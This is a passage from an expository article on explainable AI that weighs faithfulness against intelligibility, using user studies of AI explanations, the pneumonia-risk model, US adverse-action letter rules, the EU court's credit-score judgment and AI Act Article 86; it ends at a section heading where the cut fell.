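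Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations partly by this kind of usefulness, which they call actionability. An explanation is actionable if it helps people make better-informed decisions and take effective action. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* likewise treats usefulness as separate from faithfulness and plausibility. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest three ways to use language models' ability to give reasons. A model could put the results of a more faithful but technical method into plain words. It could offer arguments for a person to weigh, for example by listing the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leaving the choice to the doctor. Several models could also argue for different views, so that the person deciding hears more than one side.

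They intend actionability to complement faithfulness, not replace it, and write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon." This requirement fits their first use, in which a model puts a feature-attribution chart into words, because the model may add causes that the chart does not support. They recommend checking the text against the original result. The requirement fits less well with their suggestion that decision-makers treat self-explanations as arguments rather than as reports of how the model reached its answer. A doctor can check an argument for a diagnosis against the patient's test results, and the argument may be sound even if it had no influence on the model.

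The refused loan applicant, by contrast, wants to know what would change this model's decision, and evidence about her own finances can't show her whether the letter is correct about that. If the advice in the letter is to repay $5,000 of debt, she can act on it once the bank has confirmed it by rerunning the model with that debt repaid, regardless of how the model came to write it.

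## Experiments with people who read the explanations

To find out whether an explanation is intelligible, researchers have to test it on readers, not just on the model. They also have to decide what those readers should be able to do with the explanation.

### Five things to measure in readers

Suppose the bank gives its loan officers a chart of the features that its network relies on. It could then measure:

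- how well the officers predict the network's decision on a new application, which is a common test of simulatability;
- how accurately they describe the way the network reaches its decisions;
- how often they notice that it has made a mistake;
- whether they rely on it appropriately, accepting its right decisions and overruling its wrong ones;
- how satisfied they are with the chart, or how well they feel they understand the network.

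The first four measures check what the officers say or do against a fact, while the fifth records only their opinion. Officers can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, an officer who could predict every decision might still accept all the network's mistakes.

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of software that makes recommendations to groups, participants saw six new scenarios and tried to pick the recommendation that the model would make. Before and after this test, they also rated their agreement with two statements, one about understanding how the model works and one about being able to predict it. The analysis used only the later ratings, which seems sensible because people who have just tried to predict a model have some basis for judging whether they can.

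Satisfaction is the easiest of the five to measure because it takes only a short questionnaire. But in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), an AI agent taught people about Social Security decisions, and their satisfaction correlated only weakly with their test scores. Some participants received explanations they could act on, and others received "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. People reported satisfaction with the placebic explanations too, and test scores were a better guide to which explanations were useful. The participants were new to the subject, as most loan applicants would be, so they had little chance of noticing that an explanation was empty.

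Ratings can also understate how much an explanation helps. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes an experiment by Wang and Yin in which counterfactual explanations helped people predict an AI's decisions but did not reliably raise their confidence or trust in it. A bank that chose between two refusal letters by asking applicants which they preferred might reject the one they learned more from.

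### Varying truth and completeness separately

An explanation can be unfaithful because it says something false or because it leaves something out. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) separately varied what they called soundness ("nothing but the truth") and completeness ("the whole truth"). "Your ZIP code counted against you" is sound but incomplete if the network also considered the applicant's debts. A point score that included all the network's features but simply added them up, when the network combines them in other ways, would be more complete but unsound.

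The experiment used a music recommender that worked in two stages. It first compared a participant's favorite artists with the listening habits of about 200,000 people and chose artists based on the tastes of the 15 most similar listeners. It then chose songs using 100 decision trees, which voted on each song according to features such as tempo, energy and loudness.

Kulesza and colleagues divided seventeen people, none with a background in computer science, into four groups. The participants listened to up to eight recommended songs with paper explanations in front of them, and after each song a researcher asked them why they thought the system had chosen it.

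| Group | Explanation of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Four of the 100 real trees | 15 | Yes | Three of the four best scores, and the most trust |
| Medium on both | One tree that imitated the 100 | 10 | No | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| Sound but incomplete | Four of the 100 real trees | 5 | No | Poor understanding at a high perceived cost |
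| Complete but unsound | A rule with a single feature | 15 | Yes | Second-best average score, but the three lowest trust ratings |

Each participant's score was the number of correct statements they made about the system minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. The highest score was 8.4. Contrary to what Kulesza and colleagues had expected, the fullest explanations did not overwhelm people, and the medium ones did not strike the best balance.

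The real trees were hard to read. People who received them expressed uncertainty or asked for more information an average of about seven times, compared with about three times for the others. Those who also had the overview and the longer list of listeners still ended up with a good understanding of the system, while those who didn't tended to get stuck. One woman who didn't have them said near the end of her session that she was still trying to grasp the sheet about the song choice.

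The single-feature rule had the opposite problem. One participant could not see why the system "keeps going back to" loudness and never used energy. The participant was right to be suspicious, because the real trees used both. But people in this group also thought their explanations left out important information about the system, although these explanations covered more of it than most. They seem to have noticed a fault without being able to tell what kind it was.

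Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a study of 17 people, which they themselves describe as qualitative. Each group had only four or five members, so one unusual person could change a group's ranking. The groups also differed in several ways at once, so the benefit that Kulesza and colleagues attribute to completeness may have come mainly from the overview, a flow chart of the whole process. Participants rarely consulted it, but when they did, they described the process correctly more often than when they consulted any other sheet.

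Participants lost points for saying that the system followed a path through a single tree, although the medium group's sheet showed a single tree. Someone in that group who understood the sheet perfectly could therefore get a low score. The group's low scores may mean that the simplified explanation was intelligible but misled people, which is the danger that critics of surrogate models describe.

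### Showing people the model's weights

A much larger study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), kept the model's predictions the same and changed only how much of the model people could see. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

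One version of the model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight. The researchers built the two versions to give the same predictions for the ordinary apartments in the test. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only which features went into a box labeled "model." Every participant could see all eight features of each apartment.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group who worked without a model. For each of 12 apartments, the others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The people who could see two weights were best at guessing the model's predictions. The average error in these guesses differed by as much as $129,000 between groups. But their own price estimates were hardly better than those of other groups. The average error in these estimates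 differed by at most $16,000 between groups, or about 1 percent of the average price.

Participants would have made smaller errors on the ordinary apartments if they had simply adopted the model's predictions. Those who saw the two weights understood their model better than those who had an eight-feature model with hidden weights, but did not follow it significantly more closely. In a later analysis of the same data, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw all eight weights were worse than the other groups at guessing the model's predictions.

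The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, tested whether people could catch a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued the apartment at $1.5 million, far too much. People who could see the weights could see the cause of the error, yet they corrected it less than people who could not. Those who saw two weights estimated $1.48 million on average. The effect appeared again in the second experiment, which used 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, closer to those in the rest of the country.

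The third experiment, with 1,000 people, did not. This time, participants estimated the prices of all 12 apartments before they saw the model, and then had a chance to revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved toward the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first says $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved a quarter of the way toward the prediction, which gives a weight of 0.25. On ordinary apartments, people again followed the model about equally closely whether or not they could see the model's weights. On unusual apartments, those who saw the model's weights were no longer significantly worse at correcting its error.

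Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. First, the weights may have distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, people looked at each apartment before any weights appeared. Second, people may have anchored on their guess about the model, meaning that they stayed close to a number they had just seen. In the first two experiments, that guess was still on the screen when they gave their final estimate. People who knew the weights had guessed the model's inflated price fairly well. Those who did not know them wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so their guesses were lower and closer to a sensible price, which may have helped them value the apartment.

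The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guessing step. People who saw the weights still corrected the error less, so anchoring on a guess cannot be the whole explanation. Half of the participants also saw a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among these participants, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how much they corrected the error.

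This fits the idea that the weights distract people, but does not prove it. The message also included a request to take the unusual layout into account, which was close to telling participants what to do. Nobody recorded where they looked or what they were thinking. Whatever the cause, the bank could have loan officers form their own view of an application before they see the model's explanation, and could flag applications unlike those in the model's training data.

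In the experiments, the display that was best for predicting the model's output was worse for noticing its mistakes. This is a conflict between two practical purposes, not between faithfulness and intelligibility. The two visible weights, together with a constant, made up the whole model, so they were perfectly faithful, and people could use them to predict its output.

### Explanations that argue for an answer

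Unlike a list of weights, the text that a language model writes about its own answer often contains an argument that the answer is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether such text helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave high school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an argument but usually could not solve the problems themselves.

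Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, of which four were right and four were wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers. The second also saw the model's full chain of thought, and the third saw a summary of it. The fourth read an argument for the answer, and the fifth read arguments for and against it. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the arguments afterwards. Palod and colleagues measured false trust as

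false trust = wrong answers that people accepted / all answers that people accepted

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | – |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
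| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, which the researchers attribute to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. The figures therefore do not support their conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided arguments increased false trust. Only the one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers, and the increase was about 4 percentage points. The chain of thought led them to accept many more right answers and about the same number of wrong ones.

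The arguments for and against did best on wrong answers, where acceptance fell by about 7 points. This is promising, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of 4 or 7 points could easily be due to chance. The advantage was also inconsistent. On problems participants said they could not solve, people who saw the full chain of thought judged 58.9 percent of the answers correctly, compared with 56.7 percent for those who saw the arguments for and against.

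Which explanation is best also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Palod and colleagues chose the problems so that the AI was wrong half the time, and people judged 60.4 percent of its answers correctly whether they saw the chain of thought or the two-sided arguments. If the AI were right nine times out of ten and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, those who saw the chain of thought would judge 72 percent of answers correctly, and those who saw both sides would judge 66 percent correctly. Arguments against an answer make people more suspicious of right answers as well as wrong ones, and this does more harm when most answers are right.

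Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants gave the highest rating to the one-sided argument, even though a different model had written it independently, so it had no connection with the AI's reasoning. They gave the lowest rating to the chain of thought, which DeepSeek-R1 had produced on the way to its answer, though a chain of thought may not be faithful to the model's reasoning.

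Participants did not judge answers more accurately when they found the chain of thought helpful. When they rated it as helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7 percent of the time, and their judgments were right 55.8 percent of the time. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6 percent of the answers, and their judgments were right 66.7 percent of the time. Most of the answers that followed an unhelpful chain of thought were wrong, so confusing reasoning may have been a useful warning. If so, a developer who tidied up the text to please readers would remove that warning.

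In *Explaining Too Much* (Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), participants worked on reasoning problems with an AI that showed them either the answer alone, its full reasoning, or a summary with the answer. In the preliminary results, the format affected how many problems they solved, but not how many they thought they had solved.

### Giving details all at once or step by step

If detailed explanations inform people but overload them, designers might show the details gradually, an approach usually called progressive disclosure. The reader first sees a short version and opens further parts on demand. This appears to avoid the trade-off, since nothing is false or permanently left out.

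*Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) tested this idea on 32 people. Its explanations described the data used to train an AI system rather than the system's calculations. For the bank's network, such an explanation might cover which past borrowers are in the records, which groups are missing and who collected the records. Anik and Bunt compared short and detailed versions, each with and without progressive disclosure. Participants used the explanations to assess an AI system's strengths and weaknesses.

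The detailed versions took more mental effort, but people preferred them. Participants also trusted the system more, thought it was fairer and felt that they understood more. Showing the details step by step, known as progressive disclosure, made people feel that they had learned more but did not effectively reduce the effort. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), a web page about the project, says that this approach took about as little effort as a summary, but the published abstract does not support that claim.

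The effort may not have been a serious problem. In *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), Anik and Bunt report that it averaged 3.5 on a seven-point scale even for the detailed explanations. They are more worried about the good ratings, because participants read some parts of the detailed explanations and skipped others, perhaps choosing the parts that agreed with their first impressions. Participants may therefore have felt that they understood more than they did, an effect psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

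Anik and Bunt could not determine whether this happened. They tried to measure actual understanding by checking whether participants' criticisms of the system were accurate, but they consider this a weak test. A person can name a plausible weakness without understanding much, and two people can draw different but defensible conclusions from the same facts. The clearest results are therefore about how people felt, a kind of evidence that proved unreliable in the Social Security study.

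### Conclusions that the explanation does not support

A reader can understand everything in a faithful explanation and still form a false belief about the model by inferring something the explanation does not contain. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They used a decision tree and a logistic regression that predicted the risk of disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). Both models were transparent, so the researchers could make sure that every explanation was accurate and that any false belief had to come from the reader.

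Two hundred people in the United Kingdom, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, each saw four types of explanation:

- a bar chart of how important each measurement is to the model overall;
- a map of how one person's result would change with two of the measurements;
- a counterfactual, such as "Had your Glucose been 150 and BMI been 30," the model would have predicted a low risk;
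- the model itself, as a tree or as an equation with a table of weights.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation showed whether the first statement was true, but not whether the second was. For example, the bar chart shows that glucose and BMI matter to the model, but not whether a higher value raises or lowers the risk. The correct answer to a statement that higher BMI and insulin increase the risk was therefore "impossible to infer".

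On statements that the explanations settled, participants were right 85 percent of the time with the map, 68 percent with the bar chart, 53 percent with the counterfactual and 50 percent with the model itself. With every type of explanation, they did worse on statements the explanation did not settle. They did best on these with the counterfactual, but only 39 percent recognized that it did not show which measurements were most important to the result. Guessing at random among the three responses would give the right answer a third of the time.

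Participants who drew an unsupported conclusion were also more confident than those who recognized that they could not draw one. On statements that the explanations did settle, participants who answered correctly were more confident than those who did not. Confidence was thus a reasonable guide to whether people had understood an explanation, but it was misleading about whether they had drawn conclusions that the explanation did not support.

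The survey may exaggerate the problem, because people who answer a quiz tend to assume that each question has an answer. It also had only a few statements specific to each type of explanation, so the results depend partly on how those statements were worded. Still, a refused loan applicant also expects to learn the reason from the bank's letter. If the letter contains only a chart of what matters to the network in general, she will probably take the tallest bar as the reason.

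The data from Xuan and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that explanations that are easy to understand are especially likely to mislead. People understood the map and the bar chart better than the counterfactual, and misread them more often. But the model itself was hard to understand, and people did not misread it significantly less often than the map or the chart. The participants who best understood what the explanations contained were also not significantly better or worse at recognizing what was missing. A safer conclusion is that making an explanation clearer does not help people recognize its limits.

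Mittelstadt and colleagues and Páez both wanted explainers to tell readers where a simplified model stops being accurate. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) doubt that this is enough, because an explanation leaves out so much that a full list of its limits would overwhelm people. They propose pairing explanations so that each corrects what people wrongly infer from the other. For example, if the applicant saw the finding about her ZIP code beside the advice to repay $5,000, she would be less likely to think that debt was the main reason. The two explanations need to overlap enough for her to connect them, but not so much that the second adds too little to be worth reading. Nobody has yet tested these pairs on readers.

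### Whether presentation can ease the conflict

Of these experiments, only the one on music recommendations deliberately made explanations less faithful and measured how well people understood them. The direct evidence on whether simpler but less faithful explanations help readers therefore comes from 17 people. Their results count against the assumption that such explanations are always easier to learn from, but the sample is too small to support a general rule.

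The larger studies show that presentation can change what people do with faithful information. When people were warned that an apartment was unusual, seeing the model's weights no longer put them at a disadvantage. Asking people for their own estimates first may have had the same effect, and showing them arguments against an answer may have led them to reject more wrong answers. Each of these changes gave people more to read or do, but none required a false statement about the model. Some of the apparent conflict between faithfulness and intelligibility may therefore come from poor presentation. But readers have limited attention, and showing the details step by step did not solve this.

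Presentation also helps less when the model is large. The apartment models had at most eight features and the disease models had seven, so the researchers could show the whole model on a screen. The bank cannot do this with its network, so it has to simplify before it decides how to present the result.

### What short tasks with lay readers cannot show

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public who used an unfamiliar system once, for less than two hours and often for only a few minutes. Loan officers would use the same model for years. They might learn to understand explanations that confused them at first, or stop reading the explanations.

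In a small side experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants saw the model after making each estimate. Those who saw its two weights soon began to make estimates closer to the model's predictions, before seeing its prediction for the new apartment. This suggests that people can learn quickly from a model, which would help an officer whose model is usually right. But an officer who has learned the model's weights may also adopt its mistakes and have no independent opinion to check it against.

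Expertise could also change the results in either direction. A real estate agent would probably notice, without a red warning, that three bathrooms is odd for a tiny apartment. But an expert might read more into a familiar pattern in a chart than it contains. Tests on the public can't show which effect is stronger.

The stakes were also low. A participant who accepted a wrong answer to a physics problem lost 25 cents, while an applicant who acts on a bad explanation may lose two years. The applicant has more reason to study the explanation carefully and could ask someone for help, but she may also want an answer badly enough to believe the first one she gets.

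Above all, the experiments show little about whether people can recognize an explanation that misdescribes the model. Some music listeners distrusted the single-feature rule, but it was so crude that they could see something was missing. An applicant who received a detailed letter giving two missed payments as the reason would have no such clue, especially if she really had missed them.

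## Explanations in clinics, credit decisions and courts

Hospitals, lenders and courts have had to decide how much detail an explanation should contain without waiting for better experiments.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of records, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.

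The researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that another of the project's models, which used readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that kept these patients alive.

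Nobody had found this pattern in the networks themselves. The researchers assumed it was there because the networks had learned from the same kind of data. They knew how to repair it, for instance by retraining the networks without the asthma feature, but they worried more about similar patterns they had not found. Pregnant women might also have received more aggressive treatment, and a network could then have learned to send them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression, where they could correct the asthma weight by hand.

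Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to records of 14,199 of the project's patients with a generalized additive model. Such a model gives each feature its own curve instead of a single weight, so risk can stay flat until age 50 and then climb. Theirs also included terms for ten pairs of features:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

Here β₀ is the baseline, each *fⱼ* is the curve for one feature, and each *fᵢⱼ* is a heat map for a pair of features. The baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10 percent risk. If a patient's age adds 0.35, a very high fever adds 1 and everything else adds nothing, the total is −0.85, or a risk of about 30 percent. A doctor can read each contribution from a graph.

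The model was at least as accurate as the less readable methods in the same test. The table also includes a second task, predicting which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
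| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

Caruana and colleagues did not retrain the old neural networks, but they report that the networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia records, which would put them at about 0.86. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a 2017 talk, also describes the additive model as equal to the best of those networks. The hospital project had therefore had to choose between accuracy and readability, but a better training method later removed that trade-off, at least for a table of 46 medical features.

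### What doctors could and could not learn from the model

The additive model also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, but its graph made the pattern obvious, and an expert could delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. Two other graphs showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Researchers on the original project had missed both patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

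The graphs also showed faults in the data. The heart rate curve had an odd shape because 91 percent of patients had a recorded rate of zero and none had one between 40 and 120. Apparently, someone had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

Doctors could not learn from the model how dangerous pneumonia is for people with asthma who do not get intensive care, because the records contained few such cases. Anyone who redraws the asthma graph has to estimate that risk from medical knowledge. Researchers also can't check the correction by testing the model's accuracy, because the test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care. A safer model would probably score slightly worse.

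Other details of the graphs were just as hard to interpret. Predicted risk jumps at age 67, perhaps because retirees change their insurance or habits, or perhaps by chance. Caruana and colleagues warn against interpreting the curves as causal, since their shapes depend on which other features the model includes, as the vaccination weight does in Lipton's flu example.

On the readmission task, even a transparent model needed a summary, because it had 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms, too many for any doctor to read. Caruana and colleagues showed only the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients, and they acknowledge that six terms "cannot tell the full story." For a patient with a predicted risk of 93 percent, the top four were counts of earlier hospital stays. The list was incomplete, but the contribution it gave for each term was exact.

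### American refusal letters

American lenders have to make a similar selection for every applicant they refuse. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. According to *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the reasons must include the principal ones, and a lender may not simply reply that the applicant's score was too low. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the requirement is meant to make lending more transparent and to protect applicants against discrimination.

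The CFPB's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, addresses both standards. On faithfulness, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored." The lender may not leave out a principal reason, and must name the real factor even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example. On intelligibility, it sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

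Suppose a bank uses a score with twelve factors and a pass mark of 200, and refuses an applicant who gets 120. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons it gives her. The bank can pick the factors on which she fell furthest below applicants who only just passed, or furthest below applicants as a whole. The table gives invented figures for both, with the four largest gaps in bold.

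| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Gap | Average, all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 8 | 24 | **16** | 23 | **15** |
| Share of credit limits in use | 10 | 24 | **14** | 25 | **15** |
| Length of credit history | 9 | 20 | **11** | 21 | **12** |
| Recent credit applications | 8 | 17 | **9** | 14 | 6 |
| Income | 14 | 22 | 8 | 27 | **13** |
| Debt relative to income | 12 | 19 | 7 | 20 | 8 |
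| Time in current job | 10 | 15 | 5 | 16 | 6 |
| Time at current address | 8 | 12 | 4 | 13 | 5 |
| Savings | 9 | 12 | 3 | 15 | 6 |
| Number of open accounts | 11 | 13 | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Age of car | 12 | 14 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Types of credit held | 9 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 120 | 202 | 82 | 213 | 93 |

With the first method, the letter lists missed payments, use of credit, length of credit history and recent applications. With the second, it lists income instead of recent applications. Both letters are accurate, and both methods are acceptable under the commentary.

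The four reasons in the first letter account for 50 of the 82 points that separate her from people who just passed. If she raised all four to the average for that group, she would have 170 points and the bank would refuse her again. The letter is therefore a poor guide to getting the loan. The bank does not even have to say in which direction a factor counted, because the commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

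If a lender refuses credit because of an applicant's ZIP code but gives missed payments as the reason, its letter breaks the rule, however clear it is. The regulation lets lenders leave out minor factors but not make up a simpler reason.

### Whether complex models get an exception

Both of the commentary's methods assume that each factor has its own points. A neural network doesn't assign points to separate factors, so a bank that uses one must first choose a feature-attribution method, and different methods may produce different reasons. The commentary accepts other methods that produce substantially similar results, but it doesn't explain how to check this for a model without separate points.

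In its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB stated that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for credit decisions based on complex algorithms, even if their model makes this difficult. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) stated that a lender could not tick the nearest item on the checklist of common reasons in the regulation's sample forms if that item was not the real reason.

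Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It withdrew 67 documents in total that day, but the decision was "not necessarily final" because the agency was still reviewing them, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

The withdrawal did not change Regulation B or its commentary, and neither contains an exception for complex models. A bank must still accurately state the principal reasons for refusing someone credit, even if it cannot find out why its network produced that result. But the bank no longer has the agency's explicit guidance on how the rule applies to such a network, which may matter in a dispute over whether its attribution method was good enough.

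### The European judgment on credit scores

European law reaches a similar compromise in a different way. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's finances as too weak. The customer asked how the agency had reached this rating. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions like this one. The agency argued that its trade secrets limited what it had to disclose.

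The EU's Court of Justice held on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22, that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must let the customer see which of their data the agency used and how.

The Court added that an agency cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. Either could be perfectly faithful, but most people could not use it. The Court reasoned that the right exists so that people can challenge an automated decision, as the GDPR allows, and they can't do this without understanding it. Lipton had linked explanations to the power to contest a decision in much the same way.

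The complexity of a calculation does not excuse an agency from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For a refused borrower, the explanation could be a counterfactual such as "With $5,000 less debt, you would have qualified." The bank would be unwise to send only that sentence, because the borrower must also be able to understand which data the bank used.

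The Court held that trade secrets do not automatically override the right to an explanation. A company that relies on them must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A formula that would be useless to the customer may let an official check whether the short explanation given to the customer is true.

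### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right at issue in that case covers automated decisions. Banks often have a loan officer make the final decision with a model's advice, and Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many of these decisions. It applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone who considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness and some that courts and police use.

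The organization that uses the system has this duty, not the company that built it. A bank that buys a model must be able to explain what the model contributed to a decision, which may be hard if the seller keeps the details secret. The phrase "main elements" again suggests a short explanation rather than a complete one. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already grant the same right.

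Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal did not change the date for Article 86, but it did cover the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Because Article 86 depends on that definition, the delay could leave the right with little practical effect in the meantime.

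### Explanations for nurses

Legal rules can require an intelligible explanation without specifying what makes an explanation intelligible. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, first released in 2025, examined this question in German home care. The researchers interviewed and observed six nursing staff during their shifts, and separately interviewed six AI experts. They report that the staff found even correct technical explanations unintelligible, and that none of the staff expressed a wish to know how an algorithm worked.

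The staff wanted concrete examples tied to the patient in front of them. They accepted more detail on quiet evening shifts, but wanted only the conclusion when busy. Some were still learning German and avoided writing reports for fear of making mistakes. One of the AI experts complained of having "30 plots slapped down" by explanation software and said this reduced trust in the AI.

The finding about unintelligible explanations is weaker than it sounds, because the study describes interviews and observations and didn't test how well nurses understood particular explanations. Many of the quoted remarks are about training, paperwork and instructions. Faithfulness can still matter to nurses who don't ask about an algorithm. A nurse who follows advice about a dose needs the stated reason to be the real one, even if she doesn't want to see the calculation.

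The researchers want AI systems to explain to professionals why a recommendation makes sense. In their view, an explanation may leave out some detail, though less as the decision becomes more serious, but it must never give a reason that the model did not use. If nobody can verify an explanation, they think the system should normally withhold it or ask a person to confirm it. Their distinction between omitting detail and giving a false reason is close to the one Regulation B draws. They have not yet tested their proposed designs on users.

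If a nurse asked a language model why a low predicted risk made sense for a pneumonia patient with asthma, it could answer that people with asthma recognize breathing problems early and seek help. The answer would be plausible and might even be true, but it would leave out that the prediction depended on the intensive care given to asthma patients in the records.

### The "epistemic double bind"

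*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, from October 2026, concerns software that detects fake product reviews. The researchers interviewed ten people about how they spot fakes. The participants tended to trust short, plain reviews that mentioned good and bad points, and to distrust long or gushing ones. The researchers then instructed ChatGPT to classify reviews and explain its answers in terms of these cues. For one review, it generated the explanation that the writer had described the same toy as a Christmas gift for a daughter and a birthday gift for a son.

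They asked 166 people to compare these texts with highlighted words from a different classifier. Each person judged six reviews on a scale from −2 (strongly preferred the highlighting) to +2 (strongly preferred the text). On average, participants preferred the text on every measure, with scores of 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 1.04 for persuasiveness. Several participants found the highlighted words arbitrary.

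The researchers call the resulting problem an "epistemic double bind." An explanation that accurately shows what the model used may mean nothing to its readers, while one that follows human reasoning may have little to do with the model. They consider this deeper than an ordinary trade-off because the first kind of explanation must match the model's calculation, while the second must match the evidence that people can see in the review.

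The experiment illustrates this conflict but can't show that it is unavoidable. The researchers did not measure the faithfulness of either explanation, and the two came from different classifiers, so nobody knows how much faithfulness the readers gave up. The researchers also asked ChatGPT for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation," so the high ratings for trust and persuasion are less surprising. Ratings of satisfaction and understandability were almost perfectly correlated, so the questionnaire may have measured little more than a general preference for sentences over colored words.

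Explanations based on people's own cues could also reinforce their mistakes. One of the ten interviewees had believed that fake reviews are long and polished, and learned during the study that they aren't always. ChatGPT had classified all the reviews in the experiment correctly, so the ratings do not show whether its explanations would help readers notice an error.

The researchers propose that designers test whether each explanation matches the model and whether readers can use it to judge the evidence and raise objections. They also suggest combining text with a few highlighted words. The pneumonia model is some evidence that an explanation can sometimes pass both tests, since doctors could read its graphs and the graphs showed exactly what it computed. Passing both was easier in this case because the model's features, such as age and temperature, already meant something to doctors, while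 a single word in a review often means little by itself.

### How to find out which compromise works best

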